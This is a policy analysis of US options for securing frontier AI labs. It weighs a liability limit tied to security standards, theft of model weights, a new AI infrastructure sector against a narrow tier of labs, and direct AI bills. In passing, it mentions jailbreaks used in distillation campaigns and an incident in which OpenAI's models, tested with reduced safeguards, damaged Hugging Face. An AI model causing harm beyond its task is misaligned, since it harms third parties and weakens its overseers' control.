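The liability limit would raise its hardest questions if someone other than the original thief used a stolen model to do harm. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy a designated lab's best model in March. A criminal gang obtains a copy and uses it in September to break into a hospital chain. The hospitals cancel operations for two weeks, some patients suffer lasting harm, and the chain loses $400 million.

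The gang is beyond the reach of American courts, so the victims consider suing the lab for failing to protect its weights.

| Who might sue the lab | Without the limit | With the limit, if the lab met its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patients | Could claim negligence, but would have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care and that the theft led to their injuries | No, because the draft covers indirect harm |
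| The hospital chain | Could also claim negligence, though courts often reject claims between strangers for purely financial losses | No |
| The chain's insurer | Could often sue in the chain's place after paying its claim | No |
| A business customer whose private data the hackers also took | Could sue under its contract or for negligence, subject to the contract's terms | Probably not, since the limit seems to cover contract claims too |
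| The lab's investors | Could sue if the lab had misled them about its security | Unclear; they would argue that false statements, not the theft, caused their loss |

The commission's July 2020 draft would have blocked claims only for damage that an incident directly caused. Under that draft, the patients could have argued that the theft harmed them only indirectly, through the gang's later attack, and that they could therefore still sue. They would lose this argument under the later draft, which also blocks claims for damage caused indirectly.

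The timing also favors the lab. The draft's test is whether the lab complied with the standards at the time of the incident, which here would presumably mean the theft in March. If the lab complied then, its protection could cover harm from the stolen model years later, even if attackers were by then using it in ways nobody had foreseen.

The lab would also have to report the theft to CISA, but it might not learn of the theft until someone used the model. An intelligence agency may discover the copy abroad before the lab knows about the theft, so the waiver for companies that first hear of an incident from a federal agency could be especially useful to labs.

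The patients could still sue if the lab had been grossly negligent, for instance if managers had let hundreds of employees download the weights and ignored repeated warnings. The lab would probably keep its protection after an ordinary mistake, such as a poorly configured server, unless the mistake broke a standard.

### How the limit would change the lab's incentives

Even without the limit, the patients might well lose. They would need evidence that the gang had used this model, which would be hard to get because the gang could run it on its own computers and leave little trace. The lab could also blame the hackers, the gang and the hospitals' security. The limit would often block only weak claims, but the lab would still value it highly because a single successful lawsuit after a major disaster could be ruinous.

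Much depends on the standards. Suppose a new security measure would cost a lab $300 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and cost other people $20 billion. For society, the measure is worth buying because it would prevent expected losses of $1.1 billion a year (5 percent of $22 billion).

With the liability limit, the lab counts only its own loss, so the measure would save it an expected $100 million. That is less than the measure costs, so the lab does not buy it. Without the limit, if victims could recover a tenth of their losses, the expected saving would rise to $200 million, still less than the cost. The lab would buy the measure voluntarily only if victims could recover at least a fifth of their losses. If the standards required the measure, however, the lab would have to buy it to keep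 its legal protection.

These numbers are invented, and a real lab would also care about its reputation and government contracts. But the numbers show why general standards and a broad limit on liability are a bad combination for labs. A lab at SL2 could win protection from claims over a theft that only SL4 or SL5 might have prevented, and the threat of lawsuits would then give it no reason to improve its security further.

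Congress could improve the bargain by offering the full liability limit only to labs that met a standard for protecting model weights. It could instead protect labs from claims over direct harm but let indirect victims sue, or require labs to pay into a compensation fund. Each change would make the bargain less attractive to labs but leave victims better off than the draft does.

### What a security-only bargain leaves out

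The draft covers attacks on a company's systems. It would not require a lab to delay the release of a dangerous model, stop selling access to a customer who misused a model, or test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A lab could fully secure its weights and then publish them for anyone to download. RAND makes the same point about its own security levels, noting that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

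The incident at Hugging Face shows how awkward this boundary can be. A standard on isolating sensitive systems might have helped contain OpenAI's models, and the draft could have required the company to have a response plan. But the draft would not have governed how OpenAI trained the models or its decision to test them with reduced safeguards.

The liability limit could leave the victim of such an incident worse off. The draft does not define "cyber incident", so if OpenAI had been designated and had met the conditions, it could have argued that Hugging Face had no right to sue it for damage done by OpenAI's models. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a court might reject the argument, but Congress would need to rule it out if it applied the draft to labs.

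Distillation falls partly outside the draft as well. The draft takes its definition of cybersecurity risk from the Homeland Security Act, which excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Someone who trains a model on answers from an ordinary account might fit that exclusion. The campaigns that NSTM-4 describes also involve proxy accounts and jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safeguards), so the government would have a stronger case for treating them as attacks.

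Labs also have valuable ideas to protect. In a follow-up report, RAND found that the techniques behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Labs can be required to keep weights on a few guarded servers, but engineers who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them.

Stronger security could also conflict with outside scrutiny. At the higher security levels, a lab must strictly limit who can access its models and what they can take out, but independent researchers need access to find dangerous behavior. Toner warned that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that governments need. The draft has no rules for admitting outside testers safely, which a lab in the tier would need.

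Security is still important, because careful testing before release would protect the public much less if foreign spies or criminals already had a copy of the model. The bargain would support other AI rules but could not replace them.

The following table rates each provision by its value to the lab, which can differ from its value to the public.

| Provision | Value to the lab | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
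| Standards for all sectors | Low | They would probably aim near SL2, too low to stop foreign intelligence services |
| Extra requirements for one sector | Uncertain | They could address weights, but it is unclear whether the Secretary could impose them on a lab |
| Annual certificate | Low by itself | It quickly goes out of date, though the lab needs it for the liability limit |
| Government assessments | High with NSA's help, modest without it | CISA alone has less knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack |
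| Supply chain reports | Low | CISA learns more from them than the lab does |
| Threat warnings within five days, or 24 hours if imminent | High | They cover intrusions and recruited employees as well as distillation |
| Warnings after attacks on other companies | Moderate | They let labs learn from each other's breaches without direct contact |
| Priority help after an attack | Moderate for tampering or an outage, low for theft | Officials can help restore systems but cannot recall stolen weights |
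| Liability limit | Very high | It blocks lawsuits that would often fail but could be ruinous if one succeeded |

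## A tier or a new sector for frontier AI

A president could make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector by signing a memorandum. This would be easier than creating the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposed tier of systemically important critical infrastructure, which would need an act of Congress. A sector would also cover many more companies, but it would not by itself place new security duties on them, while the tier would place binding duties on a handful of labs.

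### The case for an AI sector

The fullest argument for a sector is in *The Invisible Backbone*, which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote for ARI and published in August 2026. They apply a test that CISA proposed after Congress ordered a review of the list of sectors. A new sector should meet four conditions:

1. It is a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide a common function.
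2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on the country.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

To meet the first condition, ARI defines the sector as everything whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. This includes the labs and their models, the data centers that run them, the specialized chips and the factories that make them, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power plants on the grounds of AI data centers would count too, as would fiber lines between the data centers.

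The second condition is easier for a whole sector to meet than for one lab. If one lab goes offline, many of its customers can switch to another, but they would have far fewer alternatives if every lab went offline or all the labs' models had the same hidden flaw. The evidence that a single lab's outage would be debilitating is weak, so the risk of labs failing together may be the best reason to think about AI as a sector.

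On the third condition, ARI argues that no existing authority can handle risks such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights. On the fourth, it points out that a lab cannot protect infrastructure outside the company, such as the specialized substation that serves its data center or the hubs where internet traffic is exchanged. An attack on the substation could take the data center offline for months, and most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. A lead agency could bring the lab, the utility and the network operators together to plan for the loss of a substation or hub.

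ARI wants the president to appoint the lead agency, add AI to the national plan for managing infrastructure risks, and have intelligence agencies assess threats to the sector and share what they can with industry. The lead agency would also coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. Johnson says designation also gives companies access to services, often free, such as help with incidents, security software and tailored threat intelligence.

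The plan's weakness is that designation would not supply enforceable security standards. ARI separately asks Congress for a CISA task force that would audit data centers and develop those standards with AI companies. The part of the plan most likely to make labs more secure therefore needs legislation, as the tier does.

ARI also expects designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 incident reporting law. But that law covers companies in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21," a 2013 document that NSM-22 replaced. A company in a seventeenth sector could argue that the law did not apply to it. Labs already in the information technology sector would find this harder to argue, so designation might add little.

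The definition's breadth also causes problems. Google may use some of its data centers both to run email and to train Gemini, so their "primary purpose" would be hard to establish. The chip supply chain extends to factories in East Asia, where an American lead agency has little influence. The members of such a broad sector might share information well, but they would have little in common to regulate.

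In June 2026, the American Security Project made a narrower proposal, asking the president to amend or replace NSM-22 so that AI data centers become the seventeenth sector under CISA, limited to the largest and most strategic facilities. This approach would be suited to threats such as drone strikes and power failures. But it might not cover a lab that rented all its computing power, and it would do little about employees stealing model weights.

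Mark Montgomery, the Solarium Commission's former executive director, told Congress in April 2026 that data centers fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, and that CISA leads both. The think tank's further claim that no federal agency is responsible for coordinating data center security is therefore an overstatement. The larger problem is that CISA has not explained how it divides the work. Montgomery wanted Congress to require an explanation, according to his testimony, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026).

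### The failed bid for a space sector

Advocates of a space sector have made a similar case for years. Cilluffo, Montgomery and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts for the Solarium Commission's successor project. *Time to Designate Space Systems as Critical Infrastructure* argued that armed forces, banks and power grids depended on satellites, that adversaries were already attacking them, and that no single agency led the government's work on protecting them. Russia hacked the American satellite company Viasat an hour before invading Ukraine in February 2022, to disrupt Ukrainian military communications.

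Some experts saw no need for a new space sector. Communications satellites already belonged to the communications sector, military reconnaissance satellites and GPS to the defense industrial base, and launches to transportation. These experts thought the remaining pieces, such as commercial satellites that photograph the Earth, were not yet critical enough to justify one. Others worried that a new sector would bring duplicate rules or distract officials from existing priorities.

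President Biden kept the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16 when he signed NSM-22 in 2024. According to ARI, senior officials said space was already so much a part of "many different sectors" that a separate space sector did not make sense. They also rejected a sector for the bioeconomy, which includes biotechnology, because its risks were not unique enough.

ARI argues that AI differs from space because it has no comparable regulators and faces threats that other industries do not. The second point is fair, since few other companies have an asset that a thief can copy once and use indefinitely. But the officials said they objected to a space sector because it would overlap with existing sectors, and AI overlaps with at least as many. Much of ARI's case depends on how deeply AI is embedded in other sectors.

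The space campaign also shows that a president may not act quickly even with the power to do so. Two members of Congress proposed a space sector in June 2021, and Montgomery was still asking for one in testimony in April 2026. Montgomery testified that CISA had acknowledged in 2021 that space systems should be designated. But the 2023 report, which Montgomery co-wrote, quotes CISA as promising only to "evaluate the establishment" of a space sector, so official support may have been weaker than advocates later remembered.

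### The case for the tier

Nobody seems to have proposed the tier on its own as a way to cover frontier labs, so the case for it has to be pieced together from other proposals. ARI comes closest, but it wants officials to name systemically important AI companies within a new sector. *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024 for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, recommends using the Solarium Commission's category to limit which infrastructure operators had to follow rules on AI. The rules would apply to a power company using a model but not to the lab that made it.

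The Mercatus Center's complaint about sectors nonetheless supports using the tier for labs. Officials created the sectors to share information, so they had a reason to include as many companies as possible. CISA's description of the chemical sector covers makers of perfume and vehicle paint, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos. By CISA's figures, three sectors account for more than half of the economy. A duty that applied to every company in a sector could therefore reach far more companies than intended.

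The tier would be much narrower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) estimates that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. These would fill 4 to 8 percent of the 120 places in the commission's later draft. With so few labs, officials could learn how each stored its weights and whom to call in an emergency. In its critique of a proposed system of mandatory model testing, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with about five labs, government assessments could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

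The tier also works across sectors, so officials would not have to define the AI industry. They would identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage to national critical functions. Those might be a lab, the cloud company that hosts its model and a supplier that both depend on, and officials could designate all three without putting them in the same sector.

According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was moving away from broad sectors and focusing on "crown jewels," the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. Adding an AI sector would expand the sector system just as CISA is starting to rely on it less.

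The tier's biggest advantage is its binding duties, which the Secretary of Homeland Security could enforce against a lab even though no other federal agency regulates the lab's security. Sector membership provides no such enforcer. Cilluffo and colleagues advised against giving the lead agency for space any regulatory role, partly to reassure companies that a new sector would not mean new burdens.

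This case assumes that labs would qualify and that the standards would suit them. A lab could plausibly qualify if attackers could corrupt its model, but most versions of the tier would not cover a lab merely because its weights were worth stealing. The draft's general standards would also need additions to protect those weights. Even so, Congress could make these changes to a law that already had an enforcer and a short list of companies, both of which a new sector would lack.

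### How the two compare

The table compares ARI's proposed sector with the commission's later draft.

| | AI sector | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | No limit; everything from chips to delivery | 120 at first, of which perhaps five to ten would be labs |
| Legal force | A lead agency and a forum, but no new power to impose security standards | Binding standards, assessments and penalties |
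| Speed | A president could sign the memorandum at any time | An act of Congress, then probably two years or more before duties began |
| Lead agency | CISA, if other agencies agreed | Secretary of Homeland Security, by law |
| Cost to the government | New staff for the lead agency | Staff to support and assess companies, with no money in the draft |
| Risk of favoring large labs | Lower, though they could dominate the industry council | Higher, because only designated labs would get the liability limit |

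The tier might start slowly under the draft's deadlines. The Secretary would have 12 months after enactment to set procedures for choosing companies, and up to 30 days after each designation to tell the company. A lab chosen immediately afterward might hear in month 13. The council that writes the security standards has no deadline. The Secretary would have until month 24 to turn the standards into binding rules if the council finished in 12 months, or until month 36 if it took two years.

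A lab could start receiving threat warnings well before it had any security duties. That would help if spies were already trying to steal its weights, but the government would be providing a benefit before the lab had to do anything in return. Officials might also miss these deadlines, just as CISA missed its deadline for the incident reporting rule.

A president could designate AI as a new sector faster than a tier could be set up, but labs might then wait years for a sector plan. The most recent public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. CISA gave GAO a new version in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online seven months later. The last completed national infrastructure plan is from 2013.

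The cost of leading a sector is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Cilluffo and colleagues wanted Congress to give NASA $15 million a year at first to lead the space sector, enough for 25 full-time staff. If CISA got 25 staff for AI and they worked only with five labs, each lab would have five people. If ARI's sector had 500 active companies, each staff member would have to look after 20. Officials could give some companies more attention than others, but choosing which ones would in effect create a tier.

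For companies, though, the tier would cost more than a new sector. Joining a sector takes little more than staff time, while the tier's standards could be expensive. RAND, drawing on seven American systems of security regulation, warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small companies. The tier would mostly avoid this by leaving small labs out, but those labs would also miss its benefits.

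Suppose thieves stole a model from each of the five labs in the tier and from a sixth lab that was nearly as capable. The five might be immune from lawsuits, while the sixth faced claims that could bankrupt it. Insurers and large customers would notice the difference. The sixth lab could not demand a place in the tier, especially once all 120 places were full. Congress could reduce the designated labs' advantage by offering the same liability limit to any lab that met the same security standards.

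### Who would be in charge

An AI sector would need a lead agency, and several agencies are plausible candidates. Johnson reports that ARI wants CISA to take the role. Maksimov told Johnson that there were other options but CISA made the most sense, because it already leads eight sectors and has the authority to coordinate across departments. AI is spreading through finance, energy and government, so a specialist agency might see only part of the problem.

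Matt Hayden, the former Homeland Security official whom Johnson interviewed, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should oversee AI. He had seen the same fight over space, which was "as complicated as trying to find an owner" because every agency had to accept the choice. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have played larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy, and the Brennan Center notes that CISA, Treasury and the National Security Agency share responsibility for setting up classified tests of new models.

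The 2023 space report shows how hard choosing a lead agency can be, even for outside experts. The experts most often suggested CISA and the Space Force, followed by Commerce, Transportation and NASA. Each suggestion met an objection, for example that CISA was stretched too thin or that the Defense Department was an awkward partner for commercial companies. The report recommended NASA, although NASA had shown no interest in the job. Some experts suggested joint leadership, which three existing sectors have, but another warned that such partnerships can fail.

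CISA's political position makes its claim to a larger role in AI weaker than its experience would suggest. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that Trump associates CISA with a former director's claim that the 2020 election was unusually secure. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported that Trump had nominated a new director, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, whose Senate hearing was due on November 19. A director with the president's confidence could improve relations and help CISA win that role, whether through a sector or a tier.

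The tier would settle part of the dispute by giving the main powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security by law. But the Secretary would still need help from agencies that know more about AI or foreign spies. ARI's proposed sector would need the same cooperation. ARI asks CISA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to classify AI systems, and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write guidance for data centers. Both are part of the Commerce Department.

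### Using the sectors that already exist

Labs may not need a new sector to get most of what a sector offers. The information technology sector covers software developers, so a lab can already take part in its meetings and use CISA's free services. CISA could confirm this in writing and set up a group for frontier AI within the sector. The energy sector has separate groups for electricity and for oil and gas. The electricity council consists of chief executives, who can commit their companies quickly. A similar council of five labs would be simple to arrange.

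This route would cost little, avoid a fight over which agency should lead and require no definition of the AI industry. But it would not fill the biggest gap, which is that the information technology sector has no security regulator. It could also leave chip factories and power supplies to other groups, although CISA could invite them when needed.

A lab could also join the sector through ANCHOR-CI, the forum that the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026. Hayden told Johnson that it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors and call meetings at short notice about new threats. The director could therefore add a lab even if the lab's own status was in doubt. This would probably give the lab little more than access to private meetings. Johnson's article mentions no accompanying security duties or guaranteed warnings.

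Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, thought it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the arrangements it replaced. He expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated as critical infrastructure eventually, but doubts that officials should simply copy the existing model. He said the current 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." The Congressional Research Service likewise reports that some government partnerships have attracted little interest while others seem to have helped build active communities, so the label matters less than whether companies and officials use the forum.

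Companies can also share information without a sector. The space industry set up an information-sharing center in 2019, when it had no sector, and later built a watch center to follow threats. In February 2026, Andersen discussed plans for a similar AI center, according to CyberScoop. Joining would still be voluntary for labs, but the center could provide one of a sector's main benefits much sooner than a new presidential memorandum could.

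### Combining a sector with a tier

ARI's plan already combines the two ideas by asking officials to identify systemically important entities within an AI sector. This would help because the sector is broad. Hundreds of companies could receive general warnings and attend meetings, while the few whose failure would matter most got closer attention.

If the executive branch selected labs without Congress, the labs would get priority but no new duties, like companies on the existing lists. ARI wants selection to guide security standards as well as resources, but Congress would need to pass a law to make those standards binding on an unregulated company.

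A sector would be more useful if Congress also passed the commission's draft. AI would then have a lead agency that could agree to special requirements for labs, and perhaps a vote on the council that writes the standards. But the draft also requires the consent of a security regulator, which a new sector would not automatically have. Letting the Secretary write rules for a technology as well as for a sector would solve the problem without a new sector.

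The combination therefore makes most sense if the government also wants to coordinate chips, electricity and data centers. If the aim is only to make five labs harder to rob or sabotage, the sector adds more meetings but not much security.

### Regulating AI developers directly

Congress could also regulate frontier labs as developers of frontier AI, whether or not they are infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying such rules to large companies rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

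They chose spending because the technology changes too quickly for rules based on a model's features. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. That same year, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Developers might also dispute which calculations count, such as those used to create training data. A company's annual spending is easier to measure and changes less suddenly.

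Rules for the company can also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing methods for training better models or an employee sabotaging the systems that detect intruders. A rule based on spending could also cover a lab with no customers, which the tier would probably miss.

| Company | AI sector | Tier | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with a strong model used only by its own staff | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it spends enough |
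| Lab that spends $800 million and has a model spies want | Covered | Covered only if its failure would do enough harm | Not covered |
| Cloud company that hosts vital services but does no AI research | Covered if its main purpose is running AI | Covered if its failure would do enough harm | Not covered |
| Chip factory that supplies several labs | Covered | Covered if its failure would do enough harm | Not covered |

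The spending rule would also be easier to defend in court. A lab in the tier could argue, as MetLife did, that officials had not shown why its failure would be disastrous. Under a spending rule, officials would need only the company's accounts. But spending is an imperfect measure of danger. As AI becomes cheaper to develop, a company could build a model worth stealing for well under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that Congress might have to change the figure, but expect it to do so less often than under a rule based on models. They also see a benefit in a high threshold, since it would spare start-ups.

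By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI directly, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

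Unlike the tier, these proposals address the danger that a perfectly secure lab could release a harmful model. They would be a better choice if Congress were to pass only one law about frontier AI. But the power to block a release would not stop a spy from copying weights during training, so a testing law would still need strong security requirements, and it might not give labs the intelligence they need to meet them.

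If Congress passed both kinds of law, they could conflict. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, while the commission's draft might protect a designated lab from a lawsuit over the same incident. Congress could prevent this by stating that the liability limit covers attacks on a lab but not attacks by its models.

A testing law would also face a staff shortage. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Models could therefore go untested if CAISI lacked the staff to keep up. Creating a regulator in Commerce instead of relying on CISA would not solve the staffing problem.

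### Objections to the tier

The strongest objection to the tier is that it does not exist in law. Congress rejected milder versions in 2021 and 2022, and banks and other industries would probably fight a stronger one. A president who wants to act now can create a sector, confirm that labs belong to the information technology sector, or give them priority on an existing list.

But the tier's legal force is also the reason to want it, because none of the steps a president can take alone would require an unregulated lab to protect its weights. If members of Congress are already willing to propose blocking dangerous models, they may find a security duty for five or ten labs less controversial than a law covering 120 infrastructure companies. They could put the tier's best provisions, such as deadlines for threat warnings and government assessments, in an AI bill. That would avoid another fight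 with the banks, but it would leave other vital companies without the bargain.

A more practical objection is that CISA has lost many of its staff. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, also reported that the agency was missing from public discussions of the administration's main AI security effort. But this objection applies at least as much to ARI's proposed sector, because ARI also wants CISA to lead it. The draft lets the Secretary borrow staff from other agencies with their consent, and supporting a few labs would take far fewer staff than supporting an entire industry. CISA would still have to support more than 100 other companies in the tier, so Congress should fund any new duties.

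Labs may also distrust the officials who would run the tier, because the voluntary model reviews the government has set up use classified tests. Under the AI executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, but it cannot check the answer against a public standard. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the European Union, by contrast, publishes the criteria for its risk categories.

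The commission's draft has better safeguards than an arrangement made by executive order. Suppose a lab publicly opposes the administration's use of AI in war, and the Secretary wants to punish it. The Secretary could not order an assessment without a specific reason, and the lab could contest its removal from the tier. But officials would still have wide discretion over how much help to offer after an attack, and the lab could rarely prove that a friendlier rival would have received more.
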